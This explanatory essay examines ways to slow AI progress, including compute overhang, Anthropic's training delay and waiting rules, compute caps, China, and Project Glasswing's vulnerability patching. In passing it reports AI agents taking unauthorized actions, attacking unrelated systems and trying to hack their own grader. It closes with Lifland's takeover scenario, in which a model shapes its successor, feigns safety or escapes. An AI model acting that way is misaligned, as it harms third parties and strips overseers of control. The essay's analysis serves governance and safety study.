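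The rate may be out of date. Epoch AI fitted the trend of 14 points a year to record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extended to 12 November, the trend gives 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Between Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 five months later, the record rose by about 11.5 points, almost twice the earlier rate. If that continued, a six-month pause could store about 14 points. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is one data point, and Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about 1 point on average. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so a change of pace may be difficult to confirm.

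### If AI does the research

One possible cause of faster progress is that AI models now do part of the research themselves. This came up in a 2026 dispute over an essay by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and opposes a pause. He thinks that AI is developing under fairly favorable conditions, with little unused computing power, several companies competing, and democracies controlling the supply of chips, and that a pause risks giving these up for worse ones. A critic who wants an international pause replied that stored computing power hardly matters, because once AI systems can do the research without people, progress will speed up far more than any overhang could make it.

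Tadepalli's model gives some idea of when this might be right. In the model, AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers only if two things improve fast enough. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It must also get more research done with each chip, or the fixed stock of chips will be spread more and more thinly over the tasks AI has taken on. Each kind of progress has a rate of return, and both rates must exceed one, so that the gains from each round of research more than offset the greater difficulty of the next.

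Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so the second condition is barely met. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. That figure was 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. If progress does keep accelerating, the critic is probably right that a few points of stored hardware would look small by comparison. Otherwise, an overhang could still be a significant part of the jump after a pause.

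Stored chips would matter even in the first case, because they would run the automated researchers. In Tadepalli's model, twice as many chips supply twice as much automated research labor. A training pause that let companies keep using AI for research could also build up methods faster than the threefold a year assumed above. The model cannot be used to estimate how much faster, because it leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, which a training pause would restrict.

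Leicht's answer to the critic was mostly about politics. He thinks a broad movement against AI would find a pause in only one country very attractive. He also expects a pause to badly hurt AI companies, because their investors are counting on growth, and he expects some of their chips to go to other uses. That is the case in which investment falls and almost no risk is stored up. But he also thinks governments and companies would still want advanced AI, now that they know it is possible, and would look for ways to build it with fewer chips. A pause that worked by limiting large training runs might not cover those methods.

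## Anthropic's six-week training delay and plans to slow AI research

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January but kept its smaller-scale research running. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

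Amodei wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend it if needed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. The summer halt had no visible effect on Anthropic's results, since Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on the Epoch Capabilities Index a few months later, but Fable 5.2 may not have been one of the models that the company stopped training.

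A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the November delay was a real sacrifice. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models, it might have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which should make a fake pause harder to hide.

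### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In September, Amodei had already called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also alarmed him by attacking computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

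Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period were hardly capable of deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do show such faults, and he believes that studying them for another year or two, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

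Amodei opposes stopping altogether because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His argument does not rest on overhang.

The law Amodei proposes would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's 14-day trial is a voluntary, much shorter version of this wait and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

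### How much time the six weeks gain

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much these measures would slow AI. Its model simulates a leading company's progress towards AI that can do research without people. Progress depends on computing power and on the labor of people and AI systems, and it speeds up as the AI systems improve and contribute more. The inputs are very uncertain, and the group reports the median of a wide range of outcomes.

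*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. On that estimate, catch-up recovers 39 or 40 of the 42 days, and about 5 to 7% of the delay lasts.

Such a high figure is plausible because a late start to one training run interrupts little else. Researchers keep testing methods and may be able to use the chips the run would have occupied. When the run begins, it benefits from six more weeks of research, so the resulting model should be nearly as good as any the company would otherwise have had by that date.

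The six-week delay creates a small algorithmic overhang, since the next model comes later and makes a slightly bigger step. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, or about 3 points at the faster rate seen in mid-2026. For comparison, Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points.

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial cost, because a rival could have the better product on sale for six weeks. The safety benefit depends on what Anthropic finishes before January. If the security work succeeds, the new model will be harder to steal from the start, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

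### Why a repeated wait delays more than a single one

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but it applies to every model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimated the effect of a company keeping up this wait throughout the period of accelerating progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person.

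| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, for a 60 to 90-day wait |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a 60 to 90-day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A company can make up for one late training run because nothing slows it down afterwards. Under a waiting rule, a new wait begins each time the company finishes a better model, so it always does its research with a slightly outdated one. Each generation arrives somewhat later, which also delays the next.

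As a simplified calculation of how the delays add up, suppose AI systems do all the research, and the speed of progress is proportional to the capability of the model they run on. Without a wait, capability grows exponentially at some rate *a*. With a wait of length *w*, the model doing the research is always *w* behind the best one, so the growth rate *r* satisfies *r* = *a*e^(−*rw*). A two-month wait would then stretch a six-month doubling time to a little over seven months, and a one-month doubling time to two months.

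A wait slows AI most when AI is improving itself fastest. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The effect is weaker in practice because people and chips also contribute to research. Gould and Bostock add that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They point out that Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, while a 60-day wait would gain about four months.

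Even Lifland's estimate for the longer wait may be optimistic, because he assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by dividing a large advance into several small ones. Anthropic's trial also does nothing to slow its rivals.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes a much stricter rule, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get access to a model before its developer used it to help build its successor, which would reverse the internal-public gap.

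### Moving chips from research to customers

Another way to slow research is to limit its computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. A cap on capabilities research would then push chips into other uses. The proposal gives this example:

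| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures for capabilities research include a little customer use that feeds back into training.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They doubt this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

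A cap slows AI research more than a delayed training run does because it restricts research every day. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a simple model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. But the model assumes AI cannot keep accelerating through better software alone.

Auditors would have to tell capabilities research from safety research, which is difficult because many projects contribute to both. In the web version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean argue that thorough audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Waiting periods need similar records. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break a waiting period by running its newest model on chips that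 nobody monitors.

It is not obvious that customers should get most of the freed chips. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In Gan's model, each month a capable model is in use adds some danger, and so does each step to a stronger one. Slowing research spreads the same steps over more months, which increases the total danger from months of use but leaves the danger per step unchanged. It also gives safety researchers longer to build knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger.

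In Gan's main case, capabilities research starts with half the chips. Moving chips from customers to safety, especially early on, then works almost as well as also cutting capabilities research. If full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking chips from customers would reduce that chance to 51%. These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Once capabilities research uses more than about 64% of the chips, as it does in Larsen and Dean's example, it is better to take chips from capabilities research than from customers.

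Larsen and Dean's plan would reduce deployment overhang, because customers would get nearly three times as much computing power and more people could get used to existing models. But it would add to another kind of overhang, because the chips serving those customers could later go back to research. The company would also keep earning money from customers, so it could afford to keep buying more chips.

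### Lifting the cap at once or in steps

If a company lifted the cap in Larsen and Dean's example overnight, the share of its chips used for research could rise from 20% to 66%, a 3.3-fold increase. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests it could move chips between uses fairly quickly. Customers might slow the shift, since their share of the chips would fall from 51% to 19%.

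With 3.3 times as much computing power, research would become about 1.8 times faster if, as Gan assumes, its speed rises with the square root of computing power. It would become about 2.5 times faster under the less reassuring assumption that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow research sixfold. In either case, lifting the cap would speed up progress immediately, but it would not make any existing model more capable. A better model would require a new training run. By the rough conversion used for the 2023 proposal, a run 3.3 times larger would add about 6 points on the index.

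The company's total stock of chips would also grow while the cap was in force. Suppose it grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for AI computing capacity as a whole. A 20% cap would first cut research to 30% of its former computing power, but growth would bring it back to 79% after a year and to its old level after about 15 months. A fixed percentage cap therefore slows research less over time, compared with its speed before the cap. If the company lifted the cap after a year, research would jump from 79% of its original computing power to 260%.

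A gradual exit would spread out that jump. Raising the research share each month by about a tenth of its current level would take it from 20% to 66% in a year. Under Gan's square-root rule, each monthly increase would speed up research by about 5%, on top of the effect of new chips. Regulators could stop raising the cap if they saw trouble. The company would also take longer to catch up, so more of the delay would last.

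*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* supports this kind of flexible restraint because nobody knows when slowing down will matter most. A pause that began and ended too early might leave people with no more time at the critical stage than they would have had without it, or even less. The proposal combines a hard cap on research computing, a progressive tax below the cap and a limit on individual training runs. Regulators could raise the cap at a chosen rate or vary the tax.

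However, a cap that rose as models improved would be loosest at the most dangerous stage. The AI Futures Project notes that even a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

A waiting rule does the opposite, so it could stay in force while the cap rose. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining the two, leaving politics aside, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run. A short wait also means only a small jump when the rule is lifted. Lifting a 14-day rule would give researchers a model at most two weeks newer than the one they had been using. Lifting the nine-month rule could give them one about 10 points better, at the index's trend of 14 points a year.

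A gradual exit also has to withstand political pressure, because a government that feared losing to a rival could abolish a one-year schedule in a day.

### Pacing, pausing and the fear of China

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to about 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

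The AI Futures Project also wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, compared with the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Since the American lead is much shorter than those many years, the group does not think the United States can gain enough time alone.

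Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is also skeptical of Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and setting an example for other companies to copy. He thinks the example is far from good enough and that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race too. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended the strategy with illustrative odds. If things had an 80% chance of going well with your company in the lead and a 60% chance with anyone else, stopping alone would make a bad outcome more likely. That argument does not apply to a halt that every leading company joins.

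Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing than to a pause. He writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that pacing would let people choose a speed and change it as their institutions became better prepared. But he warns that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and that politicians may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic never made up any of its six-week delay, that lead would shrink by between an eighth and a quarter. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, the delay takes away almost none of the lead, but it also hardly postpones dangerous capabilities.

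The group estimates that American companies lead China by 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from methods discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies therefore have less to copy when American companies slow down.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's more important advantage is in chips, where it leads China by about nine to one. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. The American company could give up some of its lead to improve security and still keep pace with China afterwards. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as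 much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The chip advantage could shrink if export controls failed. A lead in models could disappear faster, because a rival that stole the weights would have the American model without training it. That is a reason to slow down until security improves, and Anthropic said protecting its weights was one of the main purposes of the November delay.

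The AI Futures Project says an agreement with China could gain years or even decades, while slowing down without one would gain a year at most. An agreement could also leave far more chips outside capabilities research. The group calls these chips "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Its plan therefore includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, so that the chips would not be available to whoever restarted first.

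## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave it to about 50 organizations that build or run widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, lists Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the partners and puts Anthropic's contribution at $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that another 150 organizations later joined, from more than fifteen countries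 and from sectors such as energy, water and healthcare.

Willison quotes an Anthropic test that shows why the company was worried. Anthropic gave two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn the flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Of all the AI cases, this is the closest to a prescribed burn. The fuel is the stock of unrepaired flaws in the world's software. Neither Mythos Preview nor the decision to withhold it added to these flaws, and one that the model found in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old. The release pause held back an easy way to exploit the flaws and gave selected people time to fix some of them.

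Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, likens the coming years of attacks and repairs to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Glasswing was an attempt to get weaknesses repaired without the damage from attacks.

### From finding to repair

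According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, in their own software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

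It gave much fuller figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and serious. If the unchecked flaws rated as serious are similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

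By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed ones.

Repair was slow because it needs people at nearly every step, while a company can speed up the search for flaws by running more copies of the model. Someone has to reproduce each suspected flaw, reassess how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a patch. Users' systems remain vulnerable until they install the patch.

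Maintainers were short of time even before Glasswing. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, saying that AI-generated security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when good ones began to arrive. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. A good report takes a maintainer more time than a bad one because the maintainer then has to fix the bug.

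Some maintainers therefore asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so a maintainer with too many reports to handle risks seeing some flaws made public before fixing them. But slower reporting gives attackers more time to find a flaw before the maintainer knows about it. It makes most sense for minor flaws, which would otherwise take maintainers' time away from dangerous ones.

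Companies that own their code can patch flaws faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not report how severe those flaws were, but it suggests that staff and control over the code mattered more than having the best model.

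### The later counts

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, Anthropic probably didn't know about some patches that maintainers had made quietly, and the people who fix software were overloaded. Later records make it possible to test the first reason.

The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

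| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November | Average weekly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The number reported includes many flaws that Anthropic passed on without outside review, in some cases because maintainers asked it to. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, points out that Anthropic calls these flaws "disclosed" although it has told only the maintainers. The November figures also include flaws that other Claude models found, so the weekly averages are approximate.

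Overload looks like the main reason for the shortfall. The 90-day window cannot explain most of it, because by November every report made before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 early reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known fix. Some of the reports were probably mistaken or not worth acting on, though, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

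Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. But faster review alone would not have made software much safer, because flaws were already being reported to maintainers more than six times as fast as they were being patched. At the average patching rate since May, the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take nearly four years to patch.

An outside count from early September is even clearer evidence that repair was the bottleneck. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 26,153 suspected flaws and 421 patches on the dashboard. The number of suspected flaws had grown by about 3,100 in the fifteen weeks since May, and it grew by a further 11,800 in the eight weeks or so to 2 November. Although discovery sped up greatly, the patch rate hardly changed, from around 22 a week in the earlier period to 26 in the later one.

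Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, and he doubted some of Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings. In September the ledger listed only 202 as fixed, less than half the number on the dashboard, and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity thought this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Its percentage measures how often the model is right about the code, not how often a report leads to a useful repair.

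The model also exaggerated severity. Among the flaws for which the ledger gave ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms' figure in May was 62.4%, closer to the maintainers'. Curl fared even worse, since only one of the five findings that Stenberg received proved to be a real security flaw.

Some of the work was starting to go to waste because of delay. In 18 cases, a patch had come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. VulnCheck had noticed the same problem in June. It described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that another group had supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Duplicated work is a nuisance for maintainers, but it is also evidence that other people, possibly including attackers, can find these flaws.

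### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI did so within weeks. On 30 April, Willison (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. Willison also noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

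AISI had tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the network had no active defenses, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that did better, so the April comparison may have understated Anthropic's lead.

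Calling GPT-5.5 "generally available" is also a little misleading, because OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version, and people could use its full hacking ability only by getting around them. OpenAI gave a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to security workers it had vetted. The limited preview of that version began on 7 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

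Anthropic followed on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the same class. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked it from cybersecurity tasks and routed such requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also offered the same model with fewer safeguards under the Mythos name. It thus staged the release by ability as well as by customer, giving most people the general improvements but reserving the hacking ability for selected users.

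| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class | Restriction on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations (Mythos Preview) | Access by selection |
| By 30 April | The public (GPT-5.5) | Strict guardrails |
| 7 May | Vetted defenders (GPT-5.5-Cyber) | Fewer guardrails |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) | Requests go to a weaker model |

If the guardrails on GPT-5.5 were easy to get around, the defenders' head start was about three weeks, far less than the 90 days the industry normally allows for fixing a single flaw. If the guardrails held, the head start lasted until attackers could get a comparable model without them. With open-weight models six or seven months behind, that would have been in October or November. Attackers may not have needed to wait that long. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis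 in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as Mythos Preview when its user gave it more help.

Meanwhile the best models kept getting better at hacking. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw, and that the NCSC advised organizations to install patches within hours. A stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview's scan missed, so maintainers would need to recheck even software they had fully repaired after that scan.

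### The attacks of autumn 2026

*Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (NCSC, 2026) had warned organizations to get ready for a surge of patches. The surge had come by 3 November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, but Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expected one.

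Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using software that security testers had built for legitimate work. The software lets AI agents search a target for weaknesses and try to break in. The agents were fast, thorough and cheap to run, but they were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

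The two statements are compatible. Attackers who used to work by hand may have switched to AI, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks by more than the total. The agency may also have received many of the reports after it wrote its earlier statement.

The attackers behind the rise were mostly doing something that Glasswing was not designed to prevent, so the rise does not show that the head start failed. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. Glasswing looked mainly for unknown flaws, and finding more of those does not help an organization that has left an old patch uninstalled or a forgotten password in use.

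The attackers did not need a model like Mythos Preview either. The NCSC pointed to cheap open models and to resellers who illegally sell access to other companies' models. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike describing attackers who used older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. In one case, an agent with only rudimentary instructions broke into a healthcare organization in Argentina within 90 minutes. Withholding the strongest model from the public could not have prevented such attacks, though it may have prevented more sophisticated ones.

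Repairs can also do harm, as smoke from a prescribed burn can. Johnson writes that US policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to patch flaws AI had found. Faster discovery makes it harder for an organization to decide how long to test a patch. Testing for a month makes the patch less likely to break the organization's own systems but gives attackers a month to use the flaw.

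By one estimate, 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

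That outcome is a mildly encouraging sign of what defenders can do with AI, because they found the flaws and had a fix ready before any known mass attack. It is not evidence for Glasswing, since the researchers used other companies' models. Five days is also too short to judge by, and site owners who cut off access may have helped as much as the patch did.

### Whether the head start reduced harm

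None of the evidence from the autumn shows that Glasswing prevented harm. It did lead to repairs, some of them to software that billions of people depend on. But a repair prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw before somebody else fixed it. Prescribed burns have the same limitation, although a patched flaw does not grow back as fuel does.

The most useful missing number is therefore the rate of rediscovery. If attackers would have found 5% of the 629 patched open-source flaws before anyone else repaired them, Glasswing closed about 31 real opportunities for attack; at 50%, it closed about 315. Somebody patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so the rate is not zero, but this is weak evidence about attackers, who keep quiet about what they find.

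Whether users install the fixes matters just as much. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and Anthropic warns that this does not mean users have installed it. A fix protects only the users who install it, and it may put the others in more danger, because attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. Figures on how quickly users install each fix would help show whether the protection outweighed the added danger.

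Anthropic's ledger could eventually provide some of the evidence. It lists a date and a hash for each finding, a digital fingerprint that conceals the details but lets outsiders verify them later. When attackers use a previously unknown flaw, researchers could check whether Anthropic had already found it. If a Glasswing patch made the attack fail on updated systems, that would be direct evidence that the program prevented harm, but an attack through a flaw that had spent months in Anthropic's queue would count against the program, particularly against slow reporting.

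In a broader test, researchers could compare break-ins at the about 50 organizations that got the model in April with those at another 150 that got it later, over the months when only the first group had access. Wu and colleagues compared burned and unburned forest in much the same way. The groups would be hard to match because Anthropic chose the first partners for the importance of their software, which also makes them attractive targets. Researchers would also need to count break-ins at the organizations' customers, because a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software mostly endangers the people who use it.

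## Public releases held back in 2026

About 50 organizations used Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software while everyone else went without it. If people learn to cope with AI mainly by using it, holding a model back slows that learning. This is the usual argument for releasing models early and in small steps, and OpenAI has made versions of it since 2019.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

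When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion, to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It could not recall a version once people had downloaded it, so it watched how they used each one before publishing the next.

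In 2019 OpenAI gave gradual release as a reason to hold a model back, but by 2023 it was using it as a reason to release models. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass laws. Many at the company thought it safest for powerful AI to arrive soon and then develop slowly, partly because an early start would leave less of a computing overhang. This resembles the fire comparison, with frequent small steps in place of frequent small fires.

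OpenAI made the argument again in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026). Sol was the strongest of three new models. OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still released it in phases, because tests cannot cover every way that people will use a model or combine it with other tools. Early use would show whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with ordinary work.

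A small group of early users can help a company fix its safeguards, but it can't get the public used to a new model. OpenAI relies on broad access to do that. It objected to letting the government decide who gets a model first, because this keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It also keeps paying customers from OpenAI, which gives the company a financial reason to object.

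### Why Lifland thinks the gap is dangerous

Lifland also favors early public release, but his main concern is what a company does with a model before releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a loop that can end in an AI takeover. A company uses a new model for its own research, and the model helps build a more capable one, which the company then releases to the public. If the released model wants to take over and can, it does. If not, the company uses it for research and the loop repeats.

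Lifland thinks that waiting until public release to test models carefully is too late, even though the takeover in this story follows a release, because the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. By then it would also be hard to keep the successor from the public. The successor might pretend to be safe or outmaneuver the people deciding whether to release it. The company would also be under pressure to release it because of competitors and because the model would be so useful. Even if the company refused, the model might escape or somebody might steal its weights.

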